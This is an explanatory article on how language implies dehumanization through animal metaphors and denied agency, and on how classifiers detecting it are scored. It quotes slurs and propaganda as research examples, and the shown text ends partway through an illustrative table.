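# Implied dehumanization that language models miss: animal metaphors and denied agency

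## What dehumanizing language is and how its detection is scored

Dehumanization means describing or treating people as less than fully human. It has a long record in propaganda: Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020), in *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, note that vermin imagery played a prominent part in the genocides of Jews in Nazi Germany and of Tutsis in Rwanda. It also turns up in ordinary posts and jokes, often in a much quieter form, and computer programs that search for it have trouble with the quiet cases. Here are three examples, with a mask in place of the target group, meaning the people the text is about:

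- "a stupid [TARGET] rat"
- a joke that asks whether a dog or a [TARGET] is smarter, and answers that dogs obviously are
- "[TARGETS] are childish in their decision making"

The rat and dog examples come from *Beyond Hate Speech*, in which Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues tested four language models, the newest from April 2025, on a public hate-speech dataset. In *Beyond the Explicit*, Assenmacher, Piot and colleagues (2025) took the sentence about childish decisions from a psychology questionnaire and used it as a template to search Twitter and Reddit for similar posts.

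The rat insult is easy to recognize as dehumanizing. The dog joke never calls anyone an animal, so the reader has to infer that it places the group below dogs. The template contains no animals or swearing, but it describes people as unfit to make their own decisions. This is a denial of agency, which means portraying people as unable to think, decide or act for themselves.

### Haslam's dual model

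Most computational work on dehumanization borrows its theory from the psychologist Nick Haslam. In *Dehumanization* (2006), he criticized earlier writers for rarely explaining what "humanness" is, and proposed that the word covers two different things.

Some traits are uniquely human, such as civility, refinement, moral sense and higher reasoning. Other traits make up human nature, meaning that they are typical of people and central to them, whether or not animals share them. Haslam lists these as emotion, warmth, openness of mind, individual agency and depth. He compares them to wings, which are a core feature of birds but a poor way to tell birds from other creatures, since bats and insects also have them. Curiosity may likewise be central to humans without being unique to them.

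People without the uniquely human traits would seem coarse, stupid, impulsive, childish or amoral, like animals. Haslam called the denial of these traits animalistic dehumanization. People without human nature would seem cold, rigid, passive and interchangeable, like objects or machines, and he called its denial mechanistic dehumanization. He linked the animalistic form with disgust and contempt and found its typical cases in ethnic conflict. He linked the mechanistic form with indifference and found its typical cases in technology and in medicine, where doctors may treat a patient as a passive body. A writer can dehumanize the same people in both ways at once.

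Some evidence supports the split. In three studies, Haslam and his collaborators asked people to rate personality traits on both scales, and the two sets of ratings were either unrelated or negatively related. In a separate association test, participants linked artists with animals and businesspeople with automata. These groups were chosen because neither is a usual target of prejudice, to show that people can see others as slightly less than human without hating them.

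Denial of agency, in the wide sense that covers thinking and deciding as well as acting, falls into both of Haslam's categories. He put individual agency under human nature, so describing people as passive treats them as machines. But irrationality and childishness belong to the animal category, where Assenmacher and colleagues put their template about childish decisions.

### Infrahumanization

A few years before Haslam's review, Leyens, Paladino and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The emotional side of prejudice* that people regard certain complex emotions as typically human and attribute them more readily to their own group than to outsiders. This milder bias is called infrahumanization. The prefix, meaning "below", indicates that people see outsiders as less human than their own group, but still human.

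In *Emotional prejudice can lead to infra-humanisation*, Demoulin, Rodriguez Torres and colleagues (2004) describe asking students in Belgium and Tenerife what defines human nature. The most common answers were intelligence, "sentiment" and language. In French and Spanish, the word for "sentiment" refers to feelings that only humans have. The researchers call these feelings, which include love, hope, guilt and shame, secondary emotions. Primary emotions, such as fear, anger and pleasure, are those that people think animals share.

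In one experiment, Canary Islanders and mainland Spaniards read a list of 26 words that mixed primary and secondary emotions with other traits. Half the participants picked about a dozen words typical of their own group, and the other half did the same for the other group. Both groups attributed more secondary emotions to themselves than to each other, whether those emotions were pleasant or unpleasant, but attributed primary emotions equally. Participants made this distinction without having to compare anyone with an animal, and a writer can do the same by describing a group as people who feel rage and fear but never remorse.

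This evidence has a serious problem, though, because people who simply like their own group better would produce the same result. Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?*, had 600 people rate 250 emotion words. A third judged how uniquely human each emotion is, a third how pleasant it is, and a third how kind a person who regularly feels it is likely to be. Guilt, for example, is unpleasant, but a person who feels it after doing wrong seems kinder than one who doesn't. The researchers then checked the word lists of 152 infrahumanization studies. In 121 of them (79.6%), at least some of the "human" words suggested a kinder person than the "animal" words participants had to weigh them against.

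Vaes, Dapor and colleagues (2026) concede in *A Process Account of Dehumanization* that trait and emotion lists have this weakness. (Vaes also worked on the original studies.) They answer with a replication in which participants rated both how typical each trait was of a group and how human the trait was. It found that participants dehumanized outsiders beyond what prejudice explained, but the dispute remains unresolved.

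### Insults that leave people human

Anyone who labels texts has difficulty telling whether the author of a hostile post is denying people's humanity or just insulting them. Derogation means insulting or demeaning a group without denying its humanity. Vidgen and colleagues, who published the dataset behind the rat example in 2021, gave derogation its own label. Their example is a writer who hates hearing [TARGET] talk because "they sound so silly", which expresses contempt for the group but still treats its members as human.

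Bunce and colleagues quote Haslam and Stratemeyer's point that "human" is not synonymous with "good". People can dehumanize those they like, and Vaes and colleagues give sexualized women as an example. People can also compare someone to an animal or a machine as a compliment, as in Assenmacher and colleagues' examples of a man who is strong like a lion and an athlete who is a machine. So you can't tell whether a text is dehumanizing just from its tone or its use of animal words.

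In practice, dehumanization and derogation overlap a lot, and some researchers build the overlap into their measures. Mendelsohn and colleagues track dehumanization through very negative evaluation of a group, denial of agency, moral disgust and vermin metaphors. This approach has precedent in most older psychological theories, which tie dehumanization to extreme hostility. Still, a high score on negative evaluation alone could equally come from plain derogation.

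Distinguishing dehumanization from dislike is useful in practice because, as the review *Darker Demons of Our Nature* reports, "blatant" dehumanization predicts aggressive attitudes and behaviour beyond what dislike of a group predicts. "Blatant" is one of several terms in this field that must be used carefully.

### What the writer denies, and how openly

Two questions sort most examples, and the answer to one does not fix the answer to the other.

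Dehumanizing language can liken people to an animal or object (a nonhuman comparison) or deny that they have a human trait such as reason or warmth (a trait denial). Each form of dehumanization in Haslam's model can appear either way. For example, a writer can call people robots or describe them as cold and rigid.

The other question is whether the dehumanization is stated or implied. It is stated if the writer says openly that people are less than human, whether by calling them animals or by saying they lack some human trait, and implied if the writer leaves the reader to infer it. The lower right-hand example below is invented, and the others are from the opening list.

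| | Stated | Implied |
|---|---|---|
| Nonhuman comparison | "a stupid [TARGET] rat" | Which is smarter, a dog or a [TARGET]? |
| Trait denial | "[TARGETS] are childish in their decision making" | "Somebody had better decide this for the [TARGETS]" |

Real posts are messier than the table. The dog joke, for instance, is a nonhuman comparison that also denies intelligence.

Researchers use "explicit", "blatant", "implicit" and "subtle" inconsistently, to describe different mixtures of content and wording. Assenmacher and colleagues use "explicit" for comparing people with an animal, a subhuman or a machine, and "implicit" for describing them as irrational, childlike, cold or lacking agency. This distinction depends on content, so the openly worded template about childish decisions counts as implicit. Yet when they discuss their results, they also apply "implicit" to a post whose author jokes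 that some dogs are Republicans, because when one barks for no reason they all bark. That post compares people with animals, so their own scheme would make it explicit. Its wording is implicit, because the reader has to supply the idea of a mindless herd.

Psychologists use "blatant", "subtle" and "implicit" in their own ways. *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children's Evaluation*, a study of how children see gender-nonconforming peers, uses "blatant" only for explicitly likening people to animals or objects, and "subtle" for seeing people as having fewer mental states, human emotions or human traits. *The Ascent of Man* introduced a scale for blatant dehumanization on which, as Vaes and colleagues describe it, people place groups along a picture of an ape evolving into an upright human. The paper contrasts this with "subtle and implicit" dehumanization,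 which includes infrahumanization. "Implicit" can also mean unconscious, as when Demoulin and colleagues measure infrahumanization by reaction times, a sense unrelated to how a sentence is worded.

The same confusion appears in software tests. Saffari and colleagues told language models to label dehumanization as "blatant", "subtle" or "none", but did not define the terms, and every dehumanizing example in the prompt was labeled "blatant". It is therefore unclear what "subtle" meant in the models' answers.

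From here on, "stated" and "implied" describe only wording, and "nonhuman comparison" and "trait denial" describe only content, even where the original researchers used different terms.

### How to score a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category, in this case "dehumanizing" or "not dehumanizing". Researchers can train a model on labelled examples or ask a general-purpose language model to classify the text.

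One use of detection is content moderation, where false alarms are harmful. Saffari and colleagues warn that such a system might suppress people using reclaimed slurs about their own group. Another use is social research on more text than people could read. Mendelsohn and colleagues applied automatic measures to *New York Times* coverage of LGBTQ people from 1986 to 2015. They found that descriptions had become more humanizing over time, but that "homosexual" had stronger dehumanizing associations than "gay".

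To score a classifier, researchers compare its answers with human labels. Recall is the share of the truly dehumanizing texts that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of the flagged texts that are truly dehumanizing. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 from recall alone. Accuracy is the share of all texts, dehumanizing or not, that the classifier labels correctly.

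A program can get a misleadingly high F1 by labeling every text dehumanizing. The test sets that Saffari and colleagues built each hold 906 dehumanizing texts and 906 others. A program that answers "yes" to every text finds all 906 dehumanizing ones, so its recall is 100%. Half of its flags are wrong, so its precision and accuracy are both 50%. Its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7%.

That score looks like a mediocre but real result. A classifier that can partly tell dehumanizing texts from others might flag 60 of 100 dehumanizing texts and 20 of 100 others. Its recall would be 60%, its precision 75% and its accuracy 70%, and its F1 would also be 66.7%.

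Saffari and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, to tell dehumanization from other kinds of hate speech without giving it any examples. The model behaved almost like a program that always answers "yes". Its F1 was 67.8% and its accuracy was 54.2%, which implies that it flagged about 97% of the dehumanizing texts and about 88% of the other hateful ones.

In the same experiment, one simple baseline failed in the opposite way. It flags a text only when four warning signs occur together, which almost never happens. Its accuracy was also about 50%, but its F1 was 0.66% for dehumanization and 66.7% for the other category, so it matters which category a reported F1 belongs to.

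The always-yes score also depends on the test set. If a share p of the texts is dehumanizing, the always-yes program has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), which is 66.7% when half the texts are dehumanizing and 18% when a tenth are. An F1 of 60% would therefore be below the always-yes score on the first set and well above it on the second.

Precision can similarly fall when a classifier moves from a test set to real-world posts. A classifier that flags 90% of dehumanizing posts and wrongly flags 10% of all others has 90% precision on a test set where half the posts are dehumanizing. If only 10 of 1,000 posts are dehumanizing, the same classifier will correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag 99, for a precision of about 8%.

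Recall depends on which kinds of dehumanization are in the test set, but not on how rare dehumanization is. If the dehumanization is stated in 90 of 100 dehumanizing texts and implied in the other 10, a classifier can miss all 10 implied cases and still have a recall of 90%.

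## How wording implies that people are animals

Most implied comparisons with animals are metaphors. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the best-known account of how metaphors work, the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that metaphor is a way of thinking as well as a way of decorating a sentence. People make sense of something abstract or unfamiliar by treating it as something they already know well. Conceptual metaphor theory describes this as a mapping from a source domain, the familiar concept, to a target domain, the thing under discussion (Waśniewska, *A Dog or a Wolf*, 2018).

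In the metaphor "a flood of migrants", the source domain is water. Migrants correspond to the water, and the country to a container or a stretch of dry land. A reader who accepts these matches can then apply what they know about floods to migrants: a large volume is dangerous, no single drop matters, and the sensible response is a barrier. The phrase states none of these conclusions, but the word "flood" is enough for a reader to draw them.

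Different metaphors for immigration suggest different remedies. Mendelsohn and Budak (2025), in *When People are Floods*, studied metaphors in 400,000 US tweets about immigration. They note that water metaphors make stronger borders seem like the solution, while vermin and parasite metaphors make extermination seem plausible. War metaphors suggest a military response. For example, Hart (2021), in *Animals vs. Armies*, cites a *Daily Express* headline that called for the army to stop a "migrant invasion" at Calais.

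People have sometimes treated others the way an animal metaphor suggests. Waśniewska quotes an 1867 report by the US Secretary of War that described fighting Apaches as "more like hunting wild animals than any kind of regular warfare". Comparing people to cattle implies that they can be owned, and a Roman law of the third century BC set compensation by the same rule for killing another person's slave or four-footed animal. In these cases the wording and the treatment occurred together, but we can't tell from them which came first.

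Readers of an animal metaphor apply only some of the animal's traits to the person. Someone who calls a man a pig means that he is dirty, greedy or rude, not that he has a snout. Waśniewska argues that such cultural associations matter more in dehumanizing metaphors than facts about the animal. The associations vary between cultures, so a dog is a loyal companion in much of Europe, but some Muslim traditions regard dogs as impure. A reader therefore needs to know what the animal stands for in the writer's culture.

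### Cues that point to an animal

A single verb can imply that people are animals. The psychologist Shantal Marshall gave KNPR (2019), a public radio station in Nevada, the example of writing that immigrants "scurry across the border" instead of "hurry across the border". Both verbs describe the same movement, but "scurry" brings to mind a small animal, probably a pest. "Infest" is a stronger cue because its usual subjects are pests. "Scurry" on its own is weak evidence because it can also describe a person hurrying, such as a late commuter.

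Verbs for what others do to a group can also imply that its members are animals. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, George W. Bush promised to "smoke them out of their holes". Listeners could infer from the method what kind of creature he was describing, even though he named no animal.

Collective nouns such as "swarm", "flock" and "stampede" describe separate people as a mass that moves by instinct. In 2015 the British prime minister David Cameron spoke of "a swarm of people coming across the Mediterranean". Harriet Harman, the Labour leader, replied that he was talking about "people, not insects". The *Express* defended him with a dictionary definition of "swarm" as a "throng or mass moving in turmoil". The word can refer to insects or to a crowd, and Cameron's sentence doesn't show which meaning he intended. "Flock" is even harder to judge. Hart quotes a *Mirror* headline predicting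 that refugees "could flock to Britain", but people also write that shoppers flock to sales, and few readers would think of sheep in either case.

Care verbs are the most ambiguous cue. Mendelsohn and Budak list "sheltering and feeding refugees" among expressions that draw on the animal domain. The inference is that refugees are like livestock or pets, which depend on someone else to keep them alive. But these verbs are also the ordinary words for what aid workers do. The comparison to animals has to come from the context, as in the invented sentence "Stop feeding them and they'll stop coming", which sounds like advice about stray cats.

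A writer can also claim that people and animals share one behaviour, as in a headline from Waśniewska's paper, "Terrorists, like rats and cockroaches, skulk in the dark". The headline states only that terrorists hide, but the reader infers that they are filthy and should be exterminated. *Intergroup metaphors* (Haslam, Holland and Stratemeyer, 2016) describes research showing that people readily infer traits from an animal metaphor and can also infer an animal from traits.

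A text can also liken the animal to the group. In the Nazi propaganda film *Der Ewige Jude* (1940), the narrator describes actual rats at length as disease-spreading, cunning, cowardly and cruel, then adds that they are "just like the Jews among human beings". This is grammatically a claim about rats, so viewers have to reverse the comparison and apply the traits he has listed to Jews. The joke that some dogs are Republicans has the same structure but a much lighter tone. A search for sentences of the form "[TARGETS] are rats" would find neither.

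The last cue is the rigged question, as in the joke about whether a dog or a [TARGET] is smarter. It depends on what Lakoff and the literary scholar Mark Turner called the great chain of being, a ranking that places humans above animals because humans have reason and character. Comparing the group's intelligence with a dog's, as if either could be smarter, is already an insult. The answer then ranks the group below the dog. Since a dog is supposed to rank below every human, the reader can conclude that the group's members are not fully human.

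Not every unfavourable comparison with an animal implies that a person is one. "My dog is better company than my boss" insults the boss, but being good company isn't what is supposed to separate people from dogs. In the joke, the group compares badly on intelligence, which is supposed to separate people from animals.

### What makes an animal comparison offensive

People also call each other eagle-eyed, or name a football team after a lion. Haslam, Loughnan and Sun (2011) ran two studies to find out why some animal metaphors are offensive and others are not. Haslam, Holland and Stratemeyer summarize both studies.

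In the first study, participants rated forty common English animal metaphors on how offensive they were, what personality they implied, how much people dislike the animal, how genetically different it is from humans, and how much someone using the metaphor would see the other person as less than human. Their meanings varied widely. "Puppy" suggested an agreeable person and "snake" a disagreeable one, while "fox" suggested an extravert and "mouse" an introvert. On average, though, the metaphors implied that the person was depraved, disagreeable and unintelligent.

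Dislike of the animal and the implied dehumanization of the person were the strongest predictors of a metaphor's offensiveness. The two were not strongly related, so a metaphor could be offensive for either reason. Calling someone a rat, pig or leech was offensive because people find those animals repulsive. Calling someone an ape or a dog was offensive because it lowers that person's rank, even though neither animal is especially repulsive.

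Haslam and colleagues speculate that the first kind works through disgust and the second through degradation. They place Nazi images of Jews in the first group and colonial images of Africans as apes in the second. The two can occur together. An Italian Fascist magazine published between 1938 and 1943 linked Africans to apes, but linked Jews both to apes and to spiders, vipers, parasites and microbes.

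The second study presented 24 versions of one situation, in which a person uses an animal metaphor about someone else. Participants found the metaphor more offensive when the tone was hostile rather than joking, when the target was a woman, and when the target belonged to a different group from the speaker. Offensiveness closely tracked how much the speaker seemed to deny the target human attributes. The same animal word can therefore be more or less dehumanizing depending on who says it, about whom, and in what tone.

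This helps explain why calling a man "strong like a lion" doesn't dehumanize him. The reader attributes to him the strength, and perhaps the courage, of an animal that people admire. The comparison doesn't imply that he lacks reason, feelings or moral sense, or that he ranks below other people. Haslam and colleagues count "strength of an ox" as praise for the same reason.

Praising someone's strength can be dehumanizing if the writer grants them no other quality. Waśniewska describes how defenders of slavery likened enslaved people to cattle, fit only for labour. An overseer who praised a worker as an ox might have meant that the worker was good for nothing else. Anyone judging such a comparison has to consider which qualities it leaves out as well as which it attributes to the person.

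### What the wording does to readers

If readers draw inferences from metaphors, reading one should change what they think about the group it describes. Several experiments have tested this, mostly with texts about immigration, and their results conflict.

According to Hart's account of *How Dehumanization Influences Attitudes Towards Immigrants* (Utych, 2018), some participants read a text that described illegal immigration as a disease and a poison plaguing the body of the nation. Others read a text that was also negative but used literal language. The disease text made readers angrier and more disgusted than the literal one, which in turn led to more negative attitudes towards immigration. Mendelsohn and Budak cite this experiment as evidence about animal metaphors, but it tested disease metaphors, and the result may not apply to animal ones.

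Marshall and Jenessa Shapiro (2018) studied something closer to implied animal comparisons. Their first study found that the language of the US immigration debate readily makes people think of vermin. In the second, participants read a news article about immigrants. When the article contained vermin metaphors, those who identified more strongly as American felt more disgust. The third study found that such readers were also more likely to support strict immigration policies. Political identity did not have this effect.

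Hart's experiment suggests the opposite. He gave each of 170 British adults one of three versions of a short news story. One version had immigrants "swarming" and crawling into the country like a "plague", another had them "marching" in like an army, and the third had them simply "coming" in. Participants then rated eight statements from 1 to 9. Four fitted the animal and disease version (for example, that immigrants should spend time in quarantine), and the other four fitted the army version.

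Contrary to Hart's expectations, readers didn't favour the statements that matched the metaphor they had read, and the metaphors didn't increase hostility. Average agreement with the anti-immigration statements was 4.09 among readers of the metaphors and 4.53 among readers of the plain version. Hart concluded that readers resist extreme metaphors because they notice them.

The statistical evidence for resistance is weak. Hart used a lenient cut-off of p < .10, and his t value of 1.37 meets it only in a one-sided test. A one-sided test makes sense for an effect the researcher predicted, but this difference went in the opposite direction. The two-sided p value would be about .17, so the experiment is better read as finding no effect. However, it cannot rule out an effect on some readers, because each version had fewer than 60 readers, most participants leaned liberal, and Hart did not measure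 national identity, disgust or prejudice.

There is better evidence that readers noticed the wording. When Hart asked what had influenced their answers, 17 of the 55 people who had read the animal and disease version mentioned its negative language unprompted, compared with 1 of the 58 who had read the plain version. One wrote that immigrants "are PEOPLE and they do not 'swarm'". The story never called anyone an animal, so readers can notice dehumanization even when it is only implied. Hart suggests that more familiar metaphors may do more harm because they escape notice. He didn't test any, but he describes two earlier experiments on milder metaphors in which few participants thought the metaphor had affected them.

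According to Mendelsohn and Budak, McCubbins and Ramirez (2023) found that animal and vermin metaphors increased support for privately run immigration detention centres, but only among people prejudiced against Latinos. Republicans who read dehumanizing metaphors became more opposed to detention centres. By contrast, Marshall and Shapiro found that political identity did not matter, and Hart found no effect on any political group.

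Newer studies also find that the effect of disease metaphors depends on the reader. Brown, Keefer and colleagues, in *Is the Cure a Wall?*, found that describing immigration as a disease raised anti-immigrant attitudes mainly in people who worry about catching diseases. In *Metaphors matter*, Valtorta (2026) and two colleagues invented an alien people, the Vabals, to avoid existing prejudices. In three experiments, with 201, 204 and 248 participants, half read that a Vabal is "a typical parasite" and half that a Vabal is "a typical villain", with similar changes elsewhere in the text. The disease version made readers see Vabals as more like a virus and increased their willingness to exclude or indirectly harm them. In the second and third experiments, the researchers traced part of this effect to participants with medium or high sensitivity to disgust.

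These results aren't entirely consistent, but they make it unlikely that a dehumanizing metaphor has the same effect on everyone. They also provide little evidence about subtler cues, such as a single "scurry" or "flock", because none of them tested such a word on its own. Utych and Valtorta used conspicuous disease language, and Hart used seven metaphorical or related terms in a few sentences.

Researchers have also studied implied animal imagery outside the immigration debate. Haslam and colleagues describe a 2008 paper in which Goff and others examined news coverage of murder cases in Philadelphia. Jungle imagery, which fits the old comparison of Black people with apes, often appeared in coverage of African American defendants, and its use predicted death sentences. This is a correlation, so the imagery may have influenced sentencing, or some feature of the cases may have led to both the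 imagery and the sentences. In one of the paper's experiments, participants saw words related to apes and then watched a video of police violently subduing a suspect. They thought the violence was more justified if they believed the suspect was Black than if they believed he was white.

### Do animal slurs express a belief that people are subhuman?

In 2021, the psychologist Harriet Over challenged the assumption that comparing people to animals presents them as less than human, arguing that such language need not express a belief that its victims are subhuman. *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* (Enock and Over, 2023) gives several reasons to doubt the assumption. A propagandist may call people rats to stir up hatred, without believing it. Propagandists also use nonhuman comparisons for their own side. A notorious Nazi children's book compares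 Jews to poisonous mushrooms, but it also says "There are good mushrooms and there are good people". Propaganda that calls people vermin also often calls them traitors and criminals, which only humans can be.

The philosopher David Livingstone Smith, whom Enock and Over quote, takes the opposite view that dehumanizers "sincerely believe" their victims are less than human.

An audience's beliefs are easier to test than a propagandist's. In two studies, each with 208 people in the UK, Enock and Over had participants read voters' comments about two fictional political parties. For one party, seven of the ten comments included an animal slur such as "they are vermin". The comments about the other party were similar but had no slurs. The researchers switched the parties and comments around between participants so that neither could explain the result.

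The slurs made participants more willing to harm the party, for instance by signing a petition to dissolve it or restricting its funding. On a scale from 0 to 100, willingness rose from 47.3 to 58.2 in the first study and from 42.0 to 50.6 in the second.

To find out why, Enock and Over asked participants in the first study about 20 traits, some unique to humans and some not, some desirable and some not. Participants saw the party targeted by the slurs as having less of the desirable traits, such as "civilized" and "calm", and more of the undesirable ones, such as "corrupt" and "stupid", whether or not animals share those traits. Changes in how desirable the party seemed accounted for about half of the variation in how much the slurs increased harm, and changes in how human it seemed accounted for practically none. The second study used emotions in place of traits and had a similar result.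 Enock and Over conclude that the slurs made the party seem nastier without making its members seem less human.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which a slur makes a group seem less human in every respect, but it is weaker evidence against Haslam's version. Participants attributed "stupid", "uncultured" and "unrefined" more to the slurred party, and "civilized", "cultured" and "sophisticated" less. Enock and Over class the first three among the undesirable traits that people share with animals, and Haslam's model treats them as signs of animalistic dehumanization. The overall humanness score did not fall, because participants also attributed uniquely human vices, such as corruption and arrogance, more to the slurred party. Whether the slurs dehumanized anyone therefore depends partly on whether being corrupt makes a person seem more human.

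Waśniewska's account of animal stereotypes suggests why the vices rose. People attribute human failings such as greed and treachery to rats, then call someone a "rat" to attribute those failings to that person. The slur can make someone seem more scheming, which requires intelligence.

Vaes, Paladino and Haslam replied to Over in defence of the concept of dehumanization. Haslam's earlier chapter shows how a defender can accept much of Over's evidence. He and his co-authors point out that people infrahumanize outsiders, ranking them as less human but still human, without being aware of it. On this view, a propagandist can know that his victims are human, and even blame them for human crimes, while still ranking them as less human. Vaes and colleagues found that people dehumanize outsiders beyond what prejudice explains, which supports this position.

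In Valtorta's study, participants who read that Vabals are a disease rated them as more like a virus and less like people. But some may have been repeating the text, since they were rating how well words such as "disease" and "virus" described Vabals, so the result may not add support. Enock and Over's trait ratings are less prone to this problem, although political parties are an odd choice of target because people know that their members are human.

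Labelers don't have to settle this dispute, but it should affect the question they answer. It is better to ask whether the text compares people to an animal, and whether the comparison lowers them, than to ask whether the author thinks they are subhuman. People can write the same sentence whether or not they believe it. By this test, "they are rats" is dehumanizing language even if Over is right about its author. The label doesn't show that the author, or anyone who read the post, believes those people are subhuman.

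Given this dispute, it makes sense to label nonhuman comparisons, denials of human traits such as intelligence, and hostility separately. A post that calls people both vermin and traitors should keep the label for a nonhuman comparison despite the word "traitors". An animal comparison should also get that label even if it doesn't deny a human trait. The narrator of *Der Ewige Jude* calls rats cunning, so requiring such a denial would exclude his comparison, which is among the most notorious examples of dehumanizing language. With separate labels, a researcher who agrees with Over can count the rat slur as extreme derogation, and one who agrees with Haslam can count it as dehumanization, without anyone rereading the texts.

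## How wording denies people agency

A writer can deny people agency without comparing them to an animal, as in the template about people who are "childish in their decision making". Such wording is often politer than an animal slur, and some of it sounds like concern. Researchers use "agency" for several abilities, so anyone judging such a text first has to work out which one the writer has denied.

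### Feeling, acting and thinking

Tipler and Ruscher (2014), in *Agency's Role in Dehumanization*, divided agency into three kinds: the ability to feel emotion and pain, the ability to act on one's surroundings, and the ability to think and hold beliefs. A writer can choose a metaphor that leaves a group with some of these abilities and removes the rest. In their model, each combination has its own typical metaphor:

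| Metaphor | Feels | Acts | Thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animal, such as a wolf | yes | yes | no |
| Prey, such as a sheep | yes | no | no |
| Machine | no | yes | yes |
| Virus or carrier of disease | no | yes | no |

Tipler and Ruscher described vermin as "engaged in threatening behavior, but devoid of thought or emotional desire". A vermin metaphor therefore portrays a group as actively invading, breeding and spreading, but impossible to reason with, so keeping them out or killing them seems like the only option.

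Valtorta, Baldissarri and colleagues (2025) were the first to test this model, in three Italian studies reported in *Agency Attribution and Biological Dehumanisation*. In the first, 512 people rated humans, animals and viruses on 18 abilities, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Viruses averaged 5.1 for acting, but 1.7 for feeling and 2.0 for thinking. Animals averaged above 6 for feeling and acting, but 3.2 for thinking. Humans averaged about 6 or more on all three.

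The second study tested the reverse inference, from a being's capacities to what it resembles. The researchers told 237 people about a newly discovered life form called Rocri. Participants found Rocri most similar to humans when told that Rocri could feel, act and think, to animals when told that they could feel and act but not think, and to viruses when told that they could only act. Since participants knew that Rocri weren't people, the study can't show that readers would picture an animal on hearing that some human group can't think.

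In the third study, 250 people rated how Italians in general see ten real groups. Drug users scored 5.3 for acting and 2.2 for thinking. CEOs scored above 6 for both but 4.4 for feeling, which is the pattern for machines. Together, homeless people and drug users scored about as high for resembling a virus or disease (4.3) as a human being (4.4). These results fit the model well, but the researchers had picked groups that earlier work already linked to particular metaphors, so a good fit was likely. They also concede that acting and thinking are hard to separate, because a person who acts towards a goal has presumably thought about it.

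The participants did not rate rats or cockroaches, but they rated other animals as having strong feelings, so readers may not deny feelings to vermin as completely as the model predicts. Propagandists don't always deny that vermin can think, either. For example, the narrator of *Der Ewige Jude* called rats cunning. It is safer to label what a text denies people than to infer it from the choice of animal.

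### Several meanings of "agency"

In Haslam's model, people without individual agency resemble machines. Yet Tipler and Ruscher credit machines with two of their three kinds of agency.

Research on how people perceive minds gives "agency" another meaning. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 completed surveys in which people compared 13 characters, two at a time, on one of 18 mental capacities. The answers fell along two dimensions: agency (the capacity to plan, think and intend) and experience (the capacity to feel sensations and emotions). *Human, or Less than Human?*, an In-Mind article by Haslam's group, calls these dimensions very similar to his two senses of humanness. Agency matches the traits that separate humans from animals, and experience matches human nature. A year earlier, Haslam had placed "agency" under human nature.

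The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because "agency" covers two abilities, planning and directing oneself. A robot can calculate and act, but it carries out someone else's instructions. "They just follow orders" therefore denies that people direct themselves, while "they act on impulse" denies that they plan. Both deny agency in the sense used here. "They don't grieve the way we do" does not, because it denies a human trait but leaves people able to make their own decisions, though Tipler and Ruscher would count it as a denial of agency too.

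### Cues that people lack agency

The examples below are invented unless a source is named.

Some verbs imply that their subject has little control. People who "accept", "obey", "wait" or "need" seem less in charge than people who "assess", "demand" or "search". One such verb means very little, since everybody waits for things, but these verbs become a cue for denied agency when a writer uses hardly any other kind for a group.

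Passive sentences are a less reliable sign of denied agency than they seem. It matters more whether the text ever shows the people doing something. In "The families were moved to another camp", the families do nothing, and the reader can't tell who moved them. Rewriting it as "Officials moved the families to another camp" identifies the officials, but the families still do nothing. "She was elected mayor" is also passive, but she probably campaigned for months.

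Wording can also present people as cargo, as in "They dumped another 200 of them on our town". The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ways to treat a person as an object, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes treating the person as inert, owned, a tool, or fungible (interchangeable with others). "Dumped" suggests something inert and unwanted, and "another 200" suggests interchangeable units. A sentence such as "The agency gave them tents" also presents people as recipients, but few readers would take it to mean that they can't do anything else.

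Grammar can make people seem interchangeable too. Mendelsohn and colleagues cite the linguist Eric Acton's research on the difference between "gays" and "the gays". Adding "the" presents separate people as a single group and implies that the speaker doesn't belong to it.

Treating adults as children is harder to notice because the words are often kind. "We have to protect them from their own choices" contains no insult. In the Italian ratings, children scored 6.0 for feeling but 3.4 for acting and 3.0 for thinking, so a writer who describes adults as childlike credits them with feelings but with much less ability to act or think.

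Writers also deny people agency by calling them sheep, parrots or bots, or by saying that someone has brainwashed them. "They vote however their pastor tells them" implies without any metaphor that somebody else does their thinking. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that even a positive stereotype, that Asians are good at maths, may dehumanize people by denying their agency or ignoring their feelings and experiences.

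The last cue is that a text never mentions what people want or believe. A long article about a strike, for example, might describe everything the strikers blocked and broke but leave out their goals and beliefs. A single sentence is too short to show this, and a short post that lacks the word "think" isn't evidence of denied agency.

### Counting who acts

Verbs are the easiest cue to automate. *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap, Prasetio and colleagues, 2017) introduced a lexicon that scores about 2,000 verbs. For each verb, three paid online workers judged whether the person doing it seemed powerful, decisive and "capable of pushing forward their own storyline". The workers saw placeholders instead of names, as in "X rescued Y", so that names wouldn't suggest the person's gender. The researchers then applied the lexicon to 772 film scripts and found that the scripts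 portrayed men with more agency than women.

They recorded power separately from agency, as one person's authority over another. Someone who implores a tribunal has less power than the tribunal, and someone who demands something of it has more. Agency doesn't require a second person, so a princess who waits for her prince has low agency whether or not he outranks her.

The workers often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, was only 0.27, and any two workers chose the same label for a verb 51% of the time. But they rarely chose opposite labels. If "moderate" counts as agreeing with either "high" or "low", agreement rises to 94%. Most of the verbs (78.1%) were labeled high-agency, and only 10.6% were labeled low-agency.

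Mendelsohn and colleagues used this lexicon to study the *New York Times*. Their program finds sentences in which the subject of the main verb contains a label for the group, looks up the verb, and calculates the share of these subjects that have high agency. Here is how it would work on six invented sentences:

| Sentence | Result |
|---|---|
| "Gay voters praised the mayor." | high |
| "Gay couples searched for a lawyer." | high |
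| "Gay residents waited for a ruling." | low |
| "Gay teenagers need support." | low |
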